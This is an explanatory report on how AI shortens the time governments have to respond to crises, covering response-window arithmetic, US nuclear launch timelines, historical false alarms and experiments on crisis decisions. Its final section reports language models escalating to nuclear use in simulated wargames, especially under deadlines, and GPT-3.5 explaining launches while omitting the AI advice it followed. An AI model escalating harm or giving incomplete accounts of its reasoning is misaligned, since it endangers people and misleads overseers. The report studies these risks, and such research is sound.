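# How AI-accelerated attacks and decisions shorten the time governments have to respond to crises

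## What response time consists of and how AI can shorten it

Crisis response is the work a government does between the first sign of a serious threat and the point at which the damage can no longer be undone. The threat may be a missile, an intrusion into hospital computers, a bank run or an unfamiliar virus. Artificial intelligence (AI) can shorten the time available by helping attackers find weaknesses and strike sooner, and by helping commanders and trading firms decide sooner. It can also give governments more time by helping them notice trouble sooner. But many government procedures still take days because they require meetings, legal reviews and signatures.

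SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises. Emergencies recur often enough for professionals to prepare for each type. In a crisis, people see a severe threat to the basic values or functioning of a society and must respond at once under deep uncertainty. A fire brigade already knows what a fire is and that it has the authority to put one out, but officials in a crisis often have to work out what they are facing and whether they may act, which delays their response.

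The *response window* is the time between the first detectable sign of a crisis and the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm. It starts when the sign could be noticed, even if nobody notices it.

### Four steps and a margin

Inside the window a government has to detect the sign, understand what is happening, authorise a response and act. (SAPEA describes a similar cycle of acquiring information, analysing it, choosing and executing.) Whether the response comes in time is then a matter of subtraction:

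margin = time until irreversible harm − (detect + understand + authorise + act)

A positive margin is time to spare, and a negative one means the response arrives after the harm. The figures below are invented and are all in hours.

| Situation | Time to harm | Detect | Understand | Authorise | Act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 72 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 | +12 |
| AI halves the time to harm | 36 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 | −24 |
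| Approval in advance cuts authorisation to 1 hour | 36 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 | −1 |
| Detection also comes 6 hours sooner | 36 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 12 | +5 |

The government needs both advance approval and earlier detection to respond in time. Advance approval alone recovers 23 of the 36 lost hours, which still leaves the government an hour late. Earlier detection alone would leave it 18 hours late.

Security engineers were comparing attack and response times long before AI was a factor. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training chapter on protecting nuclear facilities, compares the time an intruder needs with the time guards need to detect him, relay and assess the alarm, and deploy. It doesn't include time to obtain permission, presumably because guards have standing orders, whereas a government may first have to find out who is allowed to decide.

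Sandia's chapter also defines a critical detection point as the last place on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. In the invented starting case, the government needs 48 hours after detection, so it must notice the first sign within 24 hours of its appearance. If AI halves the time to harm, the critical point falls 12 hours before the first sign, and even instant detection would come too late unless some other step got shorter.

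The formula is a simplification, since real steps overlap and harm usually accumulates instead of happening all at once. Because nobody knows the durations exactly either, one of the programs that Sandia describes treats delays and response times as bell curves. If the final margin of 5 hours had a standard deviation of 10 hours, the response would come too late almost one time in three. Arriving in time doesn't guarantee success either, so Sandia multiplies the probability of interrupting the intruder by the probability of then defeating him.

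In computer security, Winn Schwartau expressed the same rule as an inequality. The time a system can hold off an attacker must exceed the time to detect the attack plus the time to react. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real values and found few. Their database of publicly disclosed breaches, which ran to 2016, held 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software, but only 150 of those had an exact discovery time, which averaged about 198 days. Four entries gave exact figures for both the theft of data and its discovery. The sample is tiny, but in all four cases the data was gone before anyone noticed, leaving the victims no time to react before the loss.

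An intruder can delay a response by hiding, but delay can also come from inside the responding institution, as in an example from Farhang and Grossklags. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome hijacked the plane and told ground control, so no one had to detect the hijacking. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. No Swiss fighter escorted it because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

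### Four routes to a shorter window

AI could shrink the margin by speeding up attacks, speeding up adversaries' decisions, multiplying attacks or giving a capability to people who lacked it. The general arguments for all four go well beyond what has been measured.

**Faster attacks.** An attacker repeats an *attack cycle* of finding a weakness, building the means to use it, striking, and adapting. Speeding up the first two steps shortens the response window only if they leave traces, such as probes of a network or purchases of unusual equipment. Cutting that preparation from weeks to hours then removes warning that defenders used to have. If preparation leaves no trace, the window opens only with the strike, so faster preparation makes strikes come sooner or more often but leaves the window the same length. Faster adaptation means that a countermeasure that took a day to approve may work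 for only an hour.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) applies the same concern to weapons that take years to modify. Construction of the first submarine in the United States' newest strategic class began in 2020 and is scheduled to continue until 2031. If AI speeds up science and technology appreciably, an adversary might find ways to defeat such systems faster than anyone can modify them. This is a forecast, and it depends on AI producing that speedup.

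**Faster decisions by adversaries.** Governments and commanders work through a *decision cycle* of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* predicts that a government with advanced AI will be able to make decisions in real time. A slower government may still be approving its reply to such an opponent's first move when the opponent makes its third, so the reply addresses a situation that has passed. Markets can also change faster than a government can respond when automated traders react to one another, even without hostile intent.

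The idea of competing cycles goes back to John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force. In the 1970s he described combat as a contest between loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). In his account, a commander wins by disrupting the enemy's loop, so that the enemy keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. The US Army and Marine Corps built doctrine on his ideas.

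Boyd's loop suits a fighter pilot better than a cabinet, because a pilot observes and decides alone. In a government, one agency collects the information, another interprets it, a minister decides, and the people who act may work for a private company. SAPEA raises this objection to related models that divide the stages of a task between humans and machines, and it also applies to Boyd's loop. Those models assume a single operator and a stable context. In a crisis, many people and machines interact, and handing more of the work to machines can make results worse because people lose track of the situation and coordination breaks down. Speeding up one office does little for a government whose offices wait for one another, and an office that decides without hearing from the others may make mistakes sooner.

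**More attacks at once** can lengthen the four steps even when the time to harm stays the same, because the same experts have to handle overlapping crises in turn. Scotti di Uccio (2025), in *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies*, describes sophisticated attackers who disable several essential services together and create more work than any single team can track. He also says that in many modern emergencies responders have minutes, or even seconds, to act. He offers no data for either claim, and he runs a security engineering firm, so both deserve some caution.

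**Quicker spread to new actors.** When AI makes a skill available to people who lacked it, officials who used to watch a handful of capable groups have to watch many more. The "understand" step also takes longer when the attacker is unfamiliar. Most of the time lost, though, is time governments would have used before a crisis to write plans and buy equipment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead. A capability that seems remote at one assessment could be widely available by the next.

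### How AI can add time

The same technology can lengthen the margin by shortening the first two steps. The evidence is strongest for weather forecasting. SAPEA reports that for some events AI forecasts match or beat physics-based models with far less delay, which lets authorities move supplies and staff before a storm arrives. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, software from the ORCHID research project sorted and located incoming reports for the relief organisation Rescue Global. Its operators said the software sped up their aid, though their account is weaker evidence than a timed comparison.

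Faster detection and understanding can only help so much. Even if AI cut the time for both to zero in the hypothetical 36-hour case, authorisation and action would still take 36 hours, leaving no margin. The Geneva hijacking is a counterexample to Scotti di Uccio's claim that the bottleneck is "universally" in the early stages, observing and making sense of events. If he were right, better software would solve most of the problem.

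The gains are also least certain in new kinds of crisis, where governments need them most. SAPEA finds that AI performs best on hazards that recur often in similar conditions and has trouble when no training data exist. Some systems remain overconfident when conditions have changed. Unlike a natural hazard, a human attacker can deliberately choose a method that is missing from the training data of the defender's software.

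AI can also slow the defender down. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, imagines an inflammatory video surfacing during a US confrontation with China. Because China has advanced AI, American officials cannot be sure that the video is genuine. While they check, public demands for action may grow so strong that proof of a forgery would come too late to matter. The think tank adds that an AI system that challenges leaders' assumptions may improve a decision by delaying it, although the country that pauses may also lose the initiative.

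### Measures a government can prepare

*Early warning* is detection or notification that reaches decision-makers before harm occurs or spreads. It shortens the "detect" step. It also lengthens the window when a new sensor picks up a sign that used to be invisible. Its main risk is the *false alarm*, a warning of an attack or failure that is not happening. Scotti di Uccio adds that attackers may plant false alarms in the data. How many false alarms a government should tolerate depends on how the harm from acting early and needlessly compares with the harm from acting late.

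A *pre-authorised procedure* is an action that the responsible authority approves in advance and that officials may take as soon as a stated condition, the *trigger*, is met. It shortens the "authorise" step because people debate the action beforehand, when they have time. The single hour left in the invented example is then for confirming that the trigger has occurred. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly concludes from past crises that governance works best when it can use existing institutions and monitoring. It argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and proposes agreeing "red lines" beforehand whose breach would activate set protocols.

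The main risk of a pre-authorised procedure is that the actual crisis differs from the one officials planned for. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations failed to anticipate the symptomless transmission of Covid-19. They also warn about disputed thresholds. If officials cannot agree whether a threshold has been met, they will have to debate during the crisis what they meant to settle beforehand.

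*Delegation* gives a lower official, a technical agency or a machine the authority to act without asking first. It also shortens the "authorise" step, but somebody closer to the event still exercises judgement during the crisis. The main risk is that the delegate does something that the people answerable for it would have refused. Delegated power can also outlast the crisis. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve used extraordinary powers to decide quickly. According to Chatham House, critics argue that this entrenched the dominance of technocrats and financial regulators.

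Delegating to a machine also risks *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. SAPEA cautions that a human may be unable to understand or question the machine's advice, in which case requiring human approval for each action protects little. SAPEA reads the European Union's AI Act as forbidding fully autonomous operation in high-risk uses, even when a delay of seconds matters. These uses include software that dispatches emergency services. The Act exempts military and national security systems. Its duties for high-risk uses will apply only from December 2027, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

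None of these measures gives a government the means to carry out the last step. Mengesha and colleagues ran a small pilot to assess whether a competent state could use various capabilities within the timescale of a given AI crisis without specific preparation. They found that it generally could not for 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated. They assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, and covered only a fifth of their list of 65, so the result is closer to informed opinion than to measurement. The ratings were somewhat better for cyber and biological crises, because existing agencies could already do part of the work.

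## Nuclear attack warning: decisions within minutes

A land-based missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The United States keeps the option of firing its own land-based missiles within that half hour, before the incoming warheads can destroy them. Officers would first have to detect the attack, assess it and set up a call with the president, who would then have a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

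### From launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian attack. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who became a nuclear disarmament specialist at Princeton. In his account, two military commands do most of the early work: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces.

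| Minutes after launch | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust | Detect |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real | Understand |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers | Authorise |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the attack and the options | Authorise |
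| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and confirm the attack | Understand |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Authorise |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code | Authorise |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order | Act |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles | Act |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Act |
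| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Harm |

The president gets whatever time the other steps leave over:

time to choose = flight time − time to warn and brief − time to order and launch

If the first warheads land at minute 27, the earliest arrival, 7 minutes remain (27 − 10 − 10). If they land at minute 30, 10 minutes remain, which is the upper limit Blair gave to The Japan Times (2017). Other estimates vary widely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, allows at most 12 minutes in one issue brief and 2 to 3 minutes at best in a timeline.

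Part of the disagreement may be about when the clock should start. In Blair's timeline, the president begins deliberating at minute 10, but the radars might not confirm the attack until minute 15, and a president who waited for them would have 2 minutes left. Under US procedure, officers need evidence from two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, before they assess an attack as a viable threat. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from a research centre working for the Pentagon, describes this rule. The rule is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which officers call the president before the radars have detected anything, but it may apply only to the final assessment.

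The attacker determines the missiles' flight time, but the government's own procedures use up some of it. Notifying the president and getting advisers on the line takes five minutes. Blair reports that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to take part had minimal exposure to the process. The president doesn't need the advisers' agreement. They may offer advice but must then transmit and carry out the order (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

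Missiles from a submarine near the US coast would arrive much sooner, perhaps in 10 to 15 minutes. Even if they took 15 minutes, the president would have only about 2 minutes to decide, because the same procedure needs 10 minutes for warning and briefing and 3 to send the order before warheads hit Washington. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably go undetected until they exploded.

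### Why silos create a deadline

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. A government might consider it because missiles in silos can't move, so any that haven't launched when the warheads arrive may be destroyed. Bombers, by contrast, can fly to another base if they have enough notice, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find.

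In mid-1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner noted that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before losing them. The first early-warning radars then gave commanders 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified US records. A 1975 report from Project RAND, a research programme for the US Air Force, estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). The Carter administration conceded that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but objected that a president "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so" (National Security Archive, 2019).

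Forces that can survive a strike remove most of the need to hurry. In Blair's timeline, US submarines begin launching at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. A president who waits past minute 17 may lose the silo missiles but still has the submarines. Chambers and colleagues conclude that strong pressure to launch would arise only if Russia attempted a massive strike on US nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, which they call extremely unlikely. If Russia attacked only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain.

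They also say that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. But they want to keep the ability, because an attacker who can't be sure of destroying missiles in their silos has less reason to try. Their study draws on 33 interviews with current and former insiders, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and they acknowledge that many of its conclusions are subjective. They and critics such as Blair disagree mainly about how a president would behave. The deadline matters little if presidents understand that they can wait, but it could matter a great deal if an officer wakes the president at 3 a.m. with a list of launch options.

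### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the display had the signature of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The system automatically sent the warning to other command centres, so it didn't look like a local fault. NORAD's officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launch. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had already been woken and was about to call President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false.

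Accounts differ on how long the check took. The National Security Archive says eight minutes, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says three. On Blair's timeline, a three-minute check would have ended before anyone called the president, and an eight-minute check would have ended shortly before the briefing began. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system. Investigators could not reproduce the failure.

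The second case began in the early hours of 3 June 1980, when the main US warning centres received warning of another large attack. The crew of the president's emergency flying command post taxied into take-off position. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. The equivalent aircraft in the Pacific did take off. Officers called off the alert because the warning sensors themselves showed nothing unusual. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places Brzezinski's night-time call during this alert instead of in 1979, so at least one of the two accounts has the date wrong.

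Three days later the computers produced almost the same warning. Some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), but officials handled the warning without convening a threat conference, and the flying command post stayed where it was. A faulty 46-cent chip had caused the June alarms. GAO testified in 1985 that repairing the weaknesses behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms had cost over $16 million. The milder reaction to the second June alarm is only partly reassuring, because officers who learn to distrust a warning system may also hesitate when the warning is real.

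Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that in September 1983 a new Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming US missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was largely untested. He decided that the alarm was false and did not report an attack. In later interviews, he recalled making that decision within a few minutes. The system had misidentified sunlight passing through clouds as missiles. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for ignoring protocol.

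Petrov's reasoning, which depended on his understanding of how a nuclear war might begin, would have failed at NORAD in Colorado in 1979, where the screens showed the kind of attack a Soviet planner might order. Officers there needed a second source of information. Chambers and colleagues point out that officers have identified every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. They see more danger in a crisis already under way, when fighting may have damaged the sensors and an attack seems plausible.

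### Where AI enters

Warning systems were automated long before modern AI. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that combines sensor data, calculates where missiles will land, presents options to commanders and composes authenticated messages once a human has decided. None of these functions requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples.

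*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the clearest project in sensor processing. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi also discusses two uses that remain proposals: comparing a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, and spotting faulty sensors by their unusual readings.

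The evidence on decision support shows what the Pentagon wants to buy. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to merge video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to human analysts or directly into automated workflows. The request covers space and missile threats in general and isn't specific to nuclear command.

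Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. That seems too strong, because General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that integration is already under way. They point to agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let US nuclear weapons laboratories test their models. But those laboratories do research and do not run the warning network, so the agreements are weak evidence about what officers at NORAD use.

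Accounts from 2026 leave it unclear how far AI has entered nuclear operations. In a June interview in War on the Rocks, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI for nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although work on protecting nuclear command from cyberattack had continued. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* states that integration has begun without the safety frameworks to manage it. These accounts can both be true if AI is arriving through supporting systems first. Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly arrive that way, and he worries that leaders may not know when it has shaped the intelligence they receive.

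### Would AI give the president more time or less?

Messmer argues that AI could give leaders more time by recognising patterns faster than human analysts can. Blair's timeline limits that gain to roughly three minutes. Satellites already detect a launch within a minute, and assessment takes the next three. If software cut assessment to a few seconds, the president's seven minutes would become almost ten. Software could save much less time in the other steps, because advisers would still have to answer their phones and the missiles would still need about five minutes to leave their silos. Radars still couldn't detect a missile until it came into view, so the extra minutes would come before the second sensor reported, when the president would have the least information.

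Clearer warning could be worth more than faster warning, because attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system examines 10,000 harmless heat sources a year and mistakes one in a million for an attack, causing one false alarm a century. If real attacks come once in 1,000 years, ten out of eleven alarms are false. If a second sensor repeats the first one's mistake only once in a hundred cases, and neither sensor misses an attack, false alarms that both sensors report fall to one in 10,000 years, and ten out of eleven shared alarms are real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why to require two kinds of sensor.

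The improvement depends on the sensors erring independently. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single score could introduce an error that affects both. Officers caught the 1980 fault because they could still check the sensors behind the display, and they would need to be able to do the same with a merged system. Better classification of sensor data wouldn't have prevented the alarms of 1979 or 1980, because the errors arose in the computers, not the sensors. It might have helped in 1983 if the training data had included sunlight on clouds at that angle. Messmer warns that there is little data from nuclear crises to train on.

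The opposing argument is that AI would shorten deliberation. The president would have the same amount of time to decide, but the concern is that nobody would use it to question the AI's recommendation. Shanahan expects automation bias to grow under stress. Deadlines can also affect the AI itself. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that one language model escalated sharply once it had a time limit in simulated nuclear crises at King's College London.

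AI could change warning time by much more than three minutes if it predicted an attack before launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better advance warning, which could give a government hours or days to consult. They say that the close daily watch on foreign nuclear forces has weakened since the Cold War, and continuous monitoring by software might restore some of it. But a prediction also gives a government a reason to strike first. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes this argument about "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable missiles before they fly. A false prediction would be harder to expose than the false alarms at NORAD, because radar cannot check whether a missile is about to launch. The country being watched might also fear a first strike and feel that it had less time to decide.

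Shanahan's greatest concern about stability is that AI could locate nuclear forces that are now hard to find. If software could reliably track submarines and mobile launchers, governments could no longer assume that these weapons would survive an attack, and the time pressure that now applies to silos would spread to the rest of the arsenal. This is a forecast, and in 2019 Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to US submarines on patrol. But if it came true, the harm would outweigh the benefit of any minutes that better software saved at NORAD.

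### Authority arranged in advance

A government can also authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if the president is dead or out of reach. President Eisenhower did this in 1957, and instructions completed by the end of 1959 told certain senior commanders that they could use the weapons without asking him if an attack left no time for a presidential decision. His successors kept versions of the arrangement into the 1960s. Under it, an enemy could not prevent retaliation just by destroying Washington, but an officer with a poor connection and a mistaken report could have started a nuclear war.

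By contrast, Chambers and colleagues say that the US system currently expects the president to approve a specific nuclear strike in more detail than almost any other military action, although a president could "in theory" delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons. The law of presidential succession ensures that someone always holds that authority, and mobile command posts and backup communications help to transmit the order.

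The Soviet Union automated part of the task with its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Accounts published after the Cold War describe it as semi-automatic. Once the leadership switched it on in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and test whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority passed to a small crew in a bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, cites the system in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as a reminder that machines in nuclear command are not new.

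Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on a false alarm. A leader who trusted it could switch it on and wait, since retaliation would follow even if he died. Submarines similarly let an American president wait. But the benefit depended on the sensors identifying explosions correctly, and on a bunker crew judging whether they had lost contact with Moscow because of an attack or only a broken cable.

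### Human control and lower alert levels

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding, and it does not cover the systems that inform that decision, where all three false alarms arose.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a broader commitment in a 2022 United Nations paper, cited by Shanahan, which promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Taken literally, "informing" includes warning software. A draft of the US-led declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress adopted a related statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying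 out a president's nuclear decisions. A president could satisfy such a rule even by approving the software's recommendation within two minutes.

Proposals in 2026 try to close this gap. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for agreements between states that turn the general principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for ways AI could cause a failure. Shanahan proposes requiring anyone who uses generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options to disclose it. Disclosure seems the easiest to adopt because it needs no treaty. It would also give an adviser at minute 12 a reason to ask what the radar operators saw for themselves.

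Lowering alert levels would remove the deadline, so a false alarm could no longer lead to a launch within minutes. Governments could make missiles physically slower to launch, drop launch on warning from their plans, or scrap silo missiles, as Blair and other strategists have urged. Chambers and colleagues considered the broader option of giving up prompt nuclear use but rejected it, because a president would lose a choice in extreme circumstances and adversaries would know it. They prefer to make the forces and their communications harder to destroy and to have senior advisers rehearse more often.

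The case for scrapping silo missiles is strong as long as submarines stay hidden. But without the silos, submarines would be the only US nuclear forces ready to fire at short notice, because the bombers are not on daily alert. If AI made submarines easy to track, the United States would again have only minutes to decide whether to launch, with fewer kinds of weapons in reserve.

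## Experiments on crisis decisions under time limits

Nobody can test how a president would use seven minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, so researchers give simulated crises to volunteers, cadets and language models (AI systems that learn from text and produce it). The results bear on three separate claims: that time pressure worsens human judgement, that AI advice changes human judgement, and that AI models escalate when they make the decisions themselves. The evidence is strongest for the claim about advice. There is little evidence for the claim about time pressure, because the main experiments did not compare a short limit with a longer one on the same task.

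### When the AI and the indicators disagree

In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the probability of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. That is close to the two minutes a president who waits for radar confirmation would have in Blair's timeline. Each crisis had 25 warning indicators, so a participant who read them all had about four seconds for each.

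One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment. They believed it came from a language model trained on military data, but the experimenter controlled its contents. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One of the groups with AI advice saw reliable assessments every time, while the other saw the AI fail once, when it rated an obviously low-risk crisis as highly dangerous.

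In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the 35 people who had seen only reliable assessments, 11 launched (31.4%), compared with 3 of the 34 without AI advice (8.8%) and 4 of the 44 who had seen the AI fail (9.1%). The main result therefore depends on about eight extra launches. The trusted AI also raised participants' own estimates of the risk.

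Those 11 people may not have been irrational, since the AI had a perfect record over four crises, but its assessment used only the 25 indicators that they could also see. A bigger problem is that no group received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiment may have measured deference to any adviser with a good record, not to AI in particular.

Showing people one AI failure seems to be an easy way to train them, because it brought launches back to the level of the group without AI. But the final crisis involved only a false warning, so the experiment didn't test whether these people would still follow the AI when it was right.

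### Advice from AI and advice from people

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared AI advice with human advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and had to keep their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

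Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often after advice from a human analyst when the source was well tested, but more often after advice from an AI when the source was still in testing. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people with a little knowledge of AI think they understand it but don't yet know its limits.

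Switching is not the same as automation bias, though, because participants had good reason to take advice. On average, they identified only 2.65 of 5 practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, focused on harmful switching. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They focused mainly on the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When they counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

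The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain these differences but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets attended one American institution and took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar.

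Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 civilians with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in about 45% of those rounds, would produce about 1,580 rounds with advice in total, close to the paper's count of 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which people were already right and had no reason to change their answer. The finding about wrong advice still holds, because the cadets were better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the civilians), so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often.

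### Language models in command

The thesis experiment also tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on its crises, running each model ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the warning indicators but omitted the AI recommendation, so an official reading it would not learn that the model had repeated another AI's error.

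In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London set three newer models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made it more extreme than the model had chosen.

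In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and in 16 at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give the share of each model's games in which it reached each level, and the last two exclude games a model played against itself.

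| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | Full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between the two. In open-ended games, its median peak on the scale was 175, the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median was 900, above the level of a strategic nuclear threat. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Claude's median was about 850 in both.

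In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19, just before the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war. An accident also led to GPT-5.2's other full nuclear war. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

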